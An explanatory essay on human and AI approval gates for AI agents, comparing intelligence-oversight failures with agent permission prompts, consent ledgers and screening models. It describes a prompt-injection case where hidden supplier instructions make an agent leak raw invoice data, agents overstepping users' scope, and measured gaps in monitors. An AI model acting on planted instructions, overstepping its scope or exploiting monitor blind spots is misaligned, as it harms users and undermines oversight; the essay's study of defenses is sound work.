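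Canada has a similar system with far fewer cases. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that in 2025 Canada's intelligence commissioner reviewed 14 ministerial authorizations for the country's two main intelligence agencies, and approved 13 in full and one in part. He said the agencies had made adjustments or supplied more information in response to his decisions.

The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office finds that applicants consistently understand the legal requirements well. If so, the prospect of a judge's review may be deterring weak applications. But the refusal figures would look the same if judges tended to accept what ministers had accepted.

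Two British cases show how one bad source can mislead several careful people. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, used a method for finding suspects that didn't work properly with one unusual app. The method wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism, and officers stopped five people at ports or airports as a result. GCHQ did not know the method was unreliable, so a second official reading the same intelligence would probably have believed it too. In the other case, the High Court and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal both received false evidence in proceedings about an MI5 informant known as Agent X. An investigation found serious and systemic failures in MI5's conduct, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). Ministers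 and commissioners also depend on what the agencies tell them, though neither case concerned the double lock itself.

### Two approvers can make the same mistake

Suppose two approvers each miss 20% of bad requests. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same one is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both trust the same wrong file, they miss the same requests, and the pair does no better than one approver, at 20%. In general:

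chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

If the second approver misses half of what the first missed, the pair misses 10%.

Even if two approvers never speak to each other, their errors can be far from independent, because some bad requests are harder to spot than others. If half of all bad requests are obvious and never missed, and each approver misses 40% of the rest, then each misses 20% overall. Both will miss 16% of the difficult half, which is 8% of all bad requests and twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

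Approvers may also check less carefully because someone else is checking. If having a partner raises each approver's miss rate from 20% to 45%, the two together miss about 20% even if their errors are independent, so the company pays for a second approver without catching more.

In *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021) observed hospital nurses giving drugs to children. The nurses almost always did the required double-checks, but the checks were rarely independent because the second nurse usually already had information from the first. These shared checks did not reduce errors compared with one nurse checking alone. The study was observational and covered a different kind of work, but any two busy approvers might take the same shortcut.

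The cost test from the first section shows when a second approver is worth having. In its example, a harmful request does $50,000 of damage, and an approver who catches 80% of harmful requests prevents an average of $40 of damage per request. A second, independent approver of the same quality raises the catch rate to 96% and prevents another $8. The second review costs $1, and wrongly refusing more good actions costs about $4. If the second approver waits for the first to finish, the delay costs another $6, bringing the total to about $11, more than the $8 benefit. If both review at once, the total is about $5, so the second approver is worth having.

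With $500,000 at stake, the second approver prevents an average of $80 in losses per request and pays off either way. But if both approvers make the same mistakes, the second prevents no losses, however much is at stake.

### A second approver for AI agents

The closest human counterpart to an agent with broad access is probably a system administrator, who can copy or delete almost anything on a network. Edward Snowden had this kind of access as a contractor for the National Security Agency, and in 2013 he leaked a large collection of its secret documents. The agency responded with a two-person rule that barred system administrators from doing certain sensitive work alone. An ordinary approval gate on an AI agent would not stop a human insider like Snowden, who could bypass the agent and run the command directly, so a two-person rule has to cover the engineer as well as the agent.

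The cost example suggests reserving two-person approval for actions that are irreversible and very damaging, such as deleting a live database with its backups or making a large payment. There may also be a legal reason to require it for these actions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that published incidents of agents taking unauthorized, irreversible actions have made such harm foreseeable, so a company that deploys an agent could find it hard to claim otherwise. The paper adds that the law weighs the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm, which is broadly similar to the cost test.

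Requiring a second approval adds protection only if the system that carries out the action checks for approvals from two different people and the agent can't supply either one. One person with two accounts shouldn't count twice.

A second person might not have saved Grigorev's database, because a colleague who read the same proposal could easily have agreed to it. A colleague who opened the cloud provider's own list of running systems would have been much more likely to notice that the command would delete the live platform. A second reviewer may add little unless they check a different source from the first.

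A second AI model could replace the second person, reviewing requests cheaply, in seconds and without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. How much it adds depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

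*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that models acting as judges favored answers from models similar to themselves. A model that approves an agent's requests might therefore find a request reasonable for the same bad reason the agent did.

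The 60% shouldn't go straight into the formula above, because it covers only questions that both models had already got wrong, and the formula needs the chance that the second model errs when the first one has. An approver can also miss a bad request in only one way, by allowing it. Both studies tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, mostly on questions unlike an agent's commands. They give good reason to doubt that two models' errors are independent, but they don't measure how much a second model helps.

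A company can measure how often two models miss the same bad requests from its agents by running seeded tests, which mix known bad requests with real ones. Suppose it tries 100 bad requests on two models and each allows 20. If both allow the same four, the second model catches 16 that the first missed. If both allow the same 15, it catches only five. Each model's accuracy score would be the same in both cases, so the company has to count the bad requests that both models allow.

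A second model that catches ordinary mistakes may still fail against an attacker. If both models read the same web page, one planted instruction can mislead them both, and an attacker can keep rewriting it until it does. Giving the second model only the user's original request and the exact command prevents this particular attack, but it also removes context the model might need to recognize a harmless action.

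A person and a model probably judge an action more independently than two models would, since people and models tend to fail for different reasons. That advantage shrinks if the person sees the model's verdict first and relies on it. For the few actions that justify two approvers, the software can hide each verdict until both have been submitted.

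## What the approver is shown

An approval depends on the evidence behind it, so even careful approvers can let bad requests through. The file they are shown may be wrong, which can mislead two approvers as easily as one. A fact that would change their decision may sit elsewhere in the organization and never reach them. Even if they approve the right action, someone may then carry out a different one.

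In the cost test from the first section, q is the chance that the approver stops a harmful request. It is roughly the chance that the decisive fact appears in the request, multiplied by the chance that she recognizes it. If the fact appears in only one in five harmful requests, an engineer who never overlooks anything will stop 20% of them, unless she sometimes refuses on a hunch. Concentrating harder can't raise that figure, and the gate in the first section's example had to stop 22% to break even.

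### A wrong file with many signatures

The FBI needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap an American as a suspected foreign agent. Only the government appears before the judge, so nobody argues the other side. In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and renewed it three times, for about 11 months of surveillance. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications.

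At first the approval process worked as a filter. In August 2016 government lawyers decided that the FBI needed more evidence against Page before it could apply. On September 19 the investigators received reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The reports described Page as a go-between in a conspiracy between the campaign and the Russian government. Two days later the FBI told the Justice Department it was ready to apply. It had no corroboration for Steele's specific allegations against Page and never found any.

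More senior officials than usual read the first application, including the deputy attorney general, and a different judge approved each of the four applications. But the investigators had not given the Justice Department all the relevant facts. Page had been an approved "operational contact" of another US agency from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer, and an employee there thought he had been candid. The FBI cited his contacts with the same officer as evidence that he was working for Russia, without mentioning any of this. It also left out Page's statement to an FBI informant that he had "literally never met" Paul Manafort, the campaign manager he was allegedly helping in a conspiracy.

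One of the Justice Department's lawyers asked whether Page had ever had a relationship with the other agency. The FBI case agent replied that the relationship was "dated" and "outside scope", although the agency had sent the FBI the correct dates a month earlier. The lawyer asked the right question but got a misleading answer because he had to rely on the requester for it.

In June 2017 the FBI supervisor who was to swear to the final renewal asked again whether Page had been a source. An FBI lawyer contacted the agency, whose liaison recalled that Page had a relationship with it and pointed to the documents from August 2016. The FBI lawyer forwarded this reply to the Justice Department's lawyer, who answered that there was "no need to carry it any further". The FBI lawyer then inserted the words "not a source" into the liaison's email and sent it to the supervisor, who relied on it and signed.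 The forgery would have been much harder if the agency had sent its reply directly to the supervisor.

A true statement also misled people. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted key allegations in the reports. The next two renewals mentioned the interview but said only that the source had been "truthful and cooperative", which implied that the source had confirmed what Steele wrote. In July 2018 the Justice Department cited the interview to the court as corroboration.

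The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no evidence that political bias influenced the decision to seek surveillance or that the case agents intended to mislead anyone, but it received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. It declined to speculate whether accurate applications would have failed, so the case doesn't prove that better evidence would have changed the outcome. The case still shows that a file can be inaccurate even when the people preparing it know that others will review it. Fortune (2019) quotes the inspector general's complaint that "three separate, hand-picked teams" made basic errors in an investigation that FBI officials expected others to scrutinize closely.

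### An accuracy check that starts from the application

The FBI had adopted the Woods Procedures in 2001 to prevent this, after the court complained about errors in 75 applications. The case agent has to collect a document supporting each factual statement in an application, and a supervisor reviews this "Woods File" and signs a form.

The procedure has two gaps even when everyone follows it. When a statement comes from an informant, the agent has to show only that the application reports it accurately, so a false allegation passes if it is quoted correctly. The check also goes through the application statement by statement, which makes it poorly suited to finding facts that the agent left out.

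FBI staff often didn't follow the Woods Procedures. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 applications to monitor or search Americans. The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of them, and the audit found problems in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application. The Justice Department then told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications. In another 209 places, the file lacked support that the FBI later found elsewhere. An inventory of more than 7,000 applications found at least 183 with missing or incomplete files.

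The Justice Department considered only four of the 209 errors material, meaning relevant to whether the court had grounds to approve the surveillance, and concluded that none of them undermined the court's decisions. That is somewhat reassuring, but the department was judging its own applications. The auditors also checked only whether the files supported what the applications said. They did not look for omitted facts, which were a large part of the problem in the Page case. In one of the four material errors, an application reported that the target had expressed support for an organization but omitted evidence that the target had said so to provoke a response from law enforcement.

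FBI lawyers said there would be fewer errors if the Justice Department's lawyers could look at the documents in the FBI's own computer systems, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Roles and Responsibilities* (2022). The two groups had also disagreed about which facts were material enough to include, until they agreed on new guidance. An approver who relies on the requester to select the facts may not know what else to ask for.

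The same remedy is easier to apply to software. When an agent asks to delete "orders_old", the table from the first section, and describes it as unused, that description is only the requester's account. The program that holds the command can query the database itself and show the engineer that the billing system read the table at 2 a.m. It can do this for every deletion, so the engineer sees any evidence it finds against the request, whether or not the agent considers that evidence relevant.

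### Kunduz

On October 3, 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. US investigators counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later reported 42. The investigators concluded that neither the aircrew nor the troops on the ground knew the building was a hospital, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016).

The US military had information that should have prevented the attack. MSF had given the hospital's correct coordinates to several US officials, and the hospital was on the No Strike List, a database of places that American forces must not attack. But the crew had no ready access to the list, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. General Joseph Votel, CENTCOM's commander, said the aircraft had taken off at short notice without the list loaded (Portland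 Press Herald).

The intended target was a Taliban-controlled building about 400 meters away. Afghan forces had supplied the correct coordinates, according to a US general's briefing in emptywheel's *New Problems with DOD’s Médecins Sans Frontières Story*. But the aircraft was out of its normal orbit, and its targeting system did not show the right place. The crew went by a physical description instead and picked the largest building near a field, which was the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its orbit, the system showed the intended target, but the crew "remained fixated on the physical description", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*. The American commander on the ground, who directed the attack, couldn't tell the two buildings apart and relied mainly on what his Afghan partners told him. The investigators found that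 he also lacked the authority to order the attack in those circumstances.

A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters at Bagram Air Base, which gave headquarters one more chance to stop the attack. Headquarters knew where the hospital was and had access to the No Strike List, but "did not realize" that the coordinates matched, according to General John Campbell, who commanded the US forces in Afghanistan (The Washington Times, 2015).

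The crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began calling US officials at about 2:19, but because there was fighting all around the city, it wasn't clear at first who was attacking the hospital. The message passed through several levels of command, and the attack stopped at about 2:38.

Much of this account comes from the US military's investigation of itself. MSF called the attack a war crime and demanded an independent inquiry. The investigators also blamed fatigue and the pace of operations, and noted that the hospital had no recognized medical symbol the crew could easily see at night. Checking the target against the list might still have prevented the attack, even under these conditions.

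Afterwards, the military began loading the No Strike List onto aircraft before takeoff. This helps if the crew checks the list, but the headquarters at Bagram already had it. A safer system would automatically compare each target with the list and hold the strike until the check was complete. Comparing the crew's target coordinates with those from the Afghan forces might also have been enough to stop the strike, since the two locations were 400 meters apart.

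Companies can make the same mistake with an AI agent. A customer may have told the support team never to email her former business partner, but her instruction doesn't help if it stays in the support system while a manager approves the agent's message in another program. The approval gate itself has to look up the recipient in the support system.

### When every step is permitted

At Kunduz, someone could have found the mistake by checking one target against one list. An agent's proposed action may pass every such check because the problem is in what the agent did several steps earlier.

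People who use coding agents often cannot clearly see the steps an agent takes. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Many understood an agent through the output and changes they could see, but were less sure how it used data or what else it did out of view.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But sending the file would give the auditor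 the raw invoice rows, which the user had forbidden.

The researchers built a system called the Cumulative Consent Ledger to make this visible. It works in three steps:

1. A program that the agent can't alter records each action with its actual arguments, meaning details such as the file and the recipient. It ignores the agent's own description of what it did.
2. The program tracks where each file came from. If the agent builds a new file from several others, the new file inherits the origins of all of them.
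3. Before a consequential action, the program compares the combined effect with the user's instructions and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown.

The rule about origins is deliberately cautious, because an agent may read a sensitive file and use nothing from it. Knowing an output file's origins also isn't enough to decide the invoice case, since a proper table of totals comes from the raw rows too. The program therefore has to check both what went into that file and how the agent produced it.

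A reviewer who uses the ledger sees the user's original restriction, the exact action, the relevant earlier events and a statement of the consequence. In the example, the reviewer reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen doesn't show the program's verdict, so the reviewer has to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

The researchers compared the ledger with three simpler screens in an experiment with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to decide on 12 requests, half of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions.

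| Screen | What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and all earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

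Showing people more facts produced most of the improvement, lowering approval of harmful requests from 55.0% to 32.5%. Part of that gain may be specific to the experiment, because the two simplest screens didn't show the user's restriction and the volunteers were reviewing tasks they had not set themselves. Someone who had written the restriction "summary totals only" an hour earlier might remember it and do better with a simple screen.

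It is uncertain whether organizing the facts also helped. After statistical adjustment, people who used the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people who used the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Ledger users also decided about five seconds faster. The ledger showed no benefit for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

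The extra evidence also made people refuse more good requests, which matters for the cost test. With the costs from the first section's example and the refusal rates from the experiment, a gate with the conventional prompt would lose about $1 per request, while one with the ledger would gain about $2.60. Both results are close to zero because the volunteers refused 8% to 14% of good requests, more than the 2% assumed in the example. People at work rarely see a harmful request, so they would probably refuse fewer requests, both good and harmful.

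### A summary can be confident and wrong

The ledger's statement is useful only if the program works out the consequence correctly. In a separate test with 120 harmful actions, the program detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It found 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but this fell to 75% against attacks designed to evade it and to 64% when part of the record was missing.

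A reviewer who reads a clear statement of the consequence has less reason to check the events herself. If the statement is wrong, she may approve a request that she would have questioned if she had seen only the chronological log. As a pessimistic estimate, suppose that reviewers stop 75.8% of harmful requests when the program detects the problem, as they did in the experiment, and none when it doesn't. Since the program detects 89.2%, they would stop 67.6% overall. People with the chronological log stopped 67.5%, so the advantage would disappear.

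Nobody knows how close this is to the truth, because the volunteers saw only correct statements. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong ones. Until someone runs that test, it seems wise to follow two of their design rules. Every claim in a summary should link to the events behind it, and the summary should show where evidence is missing. The phrase "truthful and cooperative" in the Page renewals would have been less misleading with a link to the interview.

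A person may not need to see the clear cases. When the program blocked actions by itself, the number of test runs in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and for another agent from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Both agents ran on small models that are much less capable than current ones. The program also blocked the unknown cases, and when its records were incomplete, the completion rate for legitimate tasks dropped to 76.7%. A reviewer's time would be better spent on those cases, each sent with a note of what is missing.

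None of this works well if the user's instructions are vague. Wang and colleagues point out that a request such as "fix this bug" gives a checker little to compare an action with. A user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions may accidentally authorize an attacker's instructions.

### Binding the action to the approval

Binding means that the action carried out matches the one approved. It failed when FBI staff mistyped search terms after a lawyer had approved them, and at Kunduz, where the commander meant one building and the crew fired on another.

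For an agent, the approval gate can enforce binding in software. When the agent proposes an action, the gate stores the tool, the recipient and all other arguments, along with a fingerprint of any file involved (a short code computed from the file's contents). The approver sees these stored details rather than the agent's paraphrase. Immediately before the action runs, the gate checks it against the stored details. If anything differs, the approval lapses and the agent has to ask again.

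Suppose the reviewer in the invoice example approves a version of report.csv that contains only totals. Hidden instructions then make the agent overwrite the file with the raw rows. A gate that checked only the file name and recipient would let the file through, because neither has changed. A gate that also checked the fingerprint would block it, because the new contents no longer match the approved version.

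An approval should also work only once, because an agent that repeats an approved payment ten times uses the same arguments each time. And it should expire after a while. For example, if the billing system starts using "orders_old" an hour after the engineer approves its deletion, the command still matches the approval, but her reason no longer holds. The gate could store that reason as a condition and check, just before deleting the table, that nothing has read the table in the past month.

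Under strict binding, a harmless change to a command can cancel the approval. The approver then gets another request, and people pay less attention as requests pile up. For low-stakes actions, it may be better to approve a range, such as refunds of up to $50 to one customer, as long as the gate enforces the limit and counts the refunds.

Approvals that expire can also be renewed without anyone rechecking the evidence. Orders to monitor Americans last 90 days at most, and FBI agents have to verify every fact again before a renewal, but in the Page case they repeated the seven original errors in all three renewals. An approval could instead be tied to particular evidence and lapse when that evidence changed. The January 2017 interview would then have sent the order back to the Justice Department at once. Someone would still have to recognize that the interview mattered, which is harder for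 software to check than a file's fingerprint.

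## What happens when approvers are asked too often

Approval fatigue is the decline in an approver's scrutiny as they receive more requests. An engineer may read her agent's first few commands carefully but approve the fortieth as soon as it appears. The quality of the evidence on her screen then hardly matters, because she isn't reading it.

Fatigue is easy to confuse with justified trust because both lead an approver to decide faster and approve more. After forty harmless commands, she has learned something about the agent, and it may be reasonable to spend less time on the next one. The two differ in how she would treat a dangerous command. If she would still notice it, or if such commands have become too rare to be worth looking for, she has lost little by relaxing.

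*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two using GitHub records. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The AI-written changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

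Yu and colleagues treat the drop in comments as a sign of habituation, arguing that people with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. That inference is weak because people comment on the faults they find, so better code would also lead to fewer comments. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

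Self-reports don't settle how carefully people review permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. The true level of care is probably lower, since few people like to describe themselves as careless. But someone who reports skimming may still stop at a command that deletes a database.

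### What an approval rate leaves out

Critics often cite a high approval rate as proof that nobody is checking. The cost test from the first section shows why that isn't enough. There, p is the chance that a request is harmful and q is the chance that the approver stops a harmful one. If f is the chance that she refuses a good request, then:

approval rate = 1 − p × q − (1 − p) × f

Two approvers can both approve 97% of requests but differ greatly in how well they catch harmful ones. One might see 3% harmful requests and refuse exactly those. The other might see only 0.1% harmful requests and approve nine out of ten of them, so that almost all the requests they refuse are harmless.

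Many critics have long called the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approved the wiretaps on Carter Page, a rubber stamp. It received 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and denied 11. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, replies that this rate alone isn't evidence of a rubber stamp because the government chooses which requests to file. Applications take time, and a rejection embarrasses lawyers who will appear before the same judges again. After thousands of applications, they know what will pass. Clarke also notes that courts approved 99.93% of requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, so the surveillance court's approval rate is hardly unusual.

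The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out leniency, since a lenient judge would also approve nearly everything. The review before the final ruling is better evidence in the court's defense. The government normally submits a draft at least a week ahead. One of the court's lawyers analyzes it, often after questioning the government, and the judge then indicates how he or she is likely to rule. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the government may respond by adding facts, narrowing the request or withdrawing it. The count of final rulings may therefore leave out applications that the judge would have refused.

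U.S. Department of Justice (2026), a letter to Congress, gives two official counts of the court's decisions in 2025. The first covers only final applications for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250, with changes to the orders in eight. The second count, by the court system's administrators, starts at the draft stage and includes physical searches. The court granted 157 of 257 proposed applications as proposed. It modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused 39% of them.

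The figure varies from year to year. In 2023 and 2024 combined, the court denied 29 of 637 proposed applications in full or in part and substantially modified another 135, for a combined 26%. Lawfare reports that a decade earlier, the court's presiding judge said 24.4% of submissions over three months had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. Judge James Boasberg, who served on the court, put the share at about 20% in remarks reported by MLex (2026). He said judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, rather than his wife, will use a particular computer.

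These changes are good evidence that somebody reads the applications. They don't show how many bad applications judges catch, because a judge who believes a false account has no reason to modify the application. The errors in the Page applications got past four judges. To measure how often a court stops bad applications, someone would need to know which ones were bad.

### Testing approvers with known bad requests

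Seeded tests, suggested earlier for pairs of AI models, also work on human approvers. The share of planted bad requests that they refuse is a direct estimate of q, so nobody has to guess how many real requests are harmful or wait for damage from the ones that were approved.

If one request in a thousand is harmful, an approver has to handle about 20,000 requests before she sees 20 harmful ones, and the company may never find out about some of those she missed. A tester can insert 20 in a month instead of waiting for real ones.

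An approver who refuses every request would catch every seeded one, so the company also has to count how many good requests she refuses. The seeded requests have to resemble real ones, or she may learn to recognize them. Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. If she stops 16 out of 20 seeded requests, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

Such a test is fairly safe to run in software. The program can change the text the approver reads without changing the underlying command, so nothing dangerous happens if she says yes.

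### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic used this method in the largest published test of people approving an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

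The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The screening model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Sampling error on the human figure is only about two percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap. Anthropic also reported how often one side stopped a command that the other let through, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed |
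|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the model's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands the model missed, about 5%. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of the model's. The commands the model missed here were also harder for people, though people and models may fail for different reasons in general.

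The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare testers who saw it early with testers who saw it late, and don't track any one person's attention. A decline in scrutiny is still the most natural explanation.

However, fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Even early on, the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, or may not have understood the commands. Shorter sessions would not fix either problem.

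If approvers performed like these testers, the $11 gate in the first section's cost example would lose money from the start. It would prevent $8.50 of damage per request early in a session and $2.50 later. A gate with an 89% catch rate would prevent $44.50 per request.

Anthropic's usage figures fit this pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse an agent. Plans come up far less often than prompts, and they describe goals that users have opinions about. But the rejections may have little to do with danger, because a user can reject a plan simply to have the work done differently.

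The 97% approval rate alone is no more conclusive than the surveillance court's record, since most prompts are harmless. It is more worrying when compared with the seeded test, in which testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous prompts. Users refuse about 3% of ordinary prompts, so danger seems to have made a refusal only four or five times as likely, although the comparison is rough because the two groups are different people. Other users stop answering prompts altogether and rely on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval had played a part in 80 of them.

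### How the screening model decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to the screening model. File reads and searches skip the check, as do actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because the user can review them later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the model, as Anthropic explains in its account of the design.

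The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it processes the same information again, this time reasoning through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own staff, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
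|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage lets more dangerous actions through, but it also removes most of the false alarms, which are numerous because harmless actions are so much more common. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 actions are dangerous. The quick stage would flag about 93 of those, along with nearly 8,500 harmless ones. A reviewer would find one real danger in about 90 alerts and would probably soon start dismissing them. After both stages, about 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones would still be flagged.

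The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the model to approve a command. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. As a result, the model sometimes lacks information it needs. For example, if an agent cancels job "abc123", the model can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic has since added some context, such as whether the code is about to go to a public site.

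In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's instruction as consent to it. For example, a user might tell an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned. Human approvers make a similar mistake when they approve an action because it sounds like part of the task.

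A blocked agent can try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry and interrupts nobody. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present at that point, it ends the process.

This fallback brings in a human only after repeated signs of trouble, which is a sensible use of their attention. But that person may be in the habit of approving nearly everything, and nobody seems to have measured whether people look more closely after such a handover. Seeded tests would be a good way to find out.

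### Limits of the comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. An engineer working on her own company's database has more reason to read a command before approving it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Overall, the 13.6% figure probably underestimates how well owners of live systems would do. They would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the model, though less than a twofold improvement would make the gate in the cost example worthwhile.

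The study also compares the model with how people ordinarily click on approval prompts, not with careful review. Anthropic itself wrote earlier that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

Anthropic sells the product and has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs. It published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. This interest is no reason to dismiss the counts, but Anthropic chose the test and the comparison. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, although the published data cover only Claude Code.

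Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from the experiment. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had an AI model grade the harm in each one. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

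Those percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged 10 in every thousand manual sessions and 30 in every thousand auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.63 manual sessions per thousand and 0.72 auto mode sessions per thousand, reversing the ranking. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates really differ this much, but the comparison depends on them. Users also choose their own mode, and some may switch to manual approval when they are working on live systems.

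Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The screening model missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. This was mostly due to the agents' own resistance, since attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with no screening at all.

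### What independent researchers found

The day after Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he accepted auto mode as better than constant prompts, because "confirmation fatigue is real". He noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of its results against planted instructions. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

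Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have repeated the experiment with the testers. An independent test of the screening model on harder cases, published four months earlier, gave much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that overstepped, partly because more than a third of all the actions were of a kind that it doesn't send to the model. Among the 160 actions that the model judged, it still missed 70.3% of those that overstepped and blocked 31.9% of those that didn't.

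Ji and colleagues say that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload is fundamentally different. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) notes that when authorization is ambiguous, holding back an action may be defensible even if the benchmark counts the action as safe. It also notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released an open benchmark for its approval system. The April test used an earlier version of auto mode, so the exact rates are out of date. Still, a catch rate measured on clearly dangerous commands probably overstates how well a screening model handles vague instructions.

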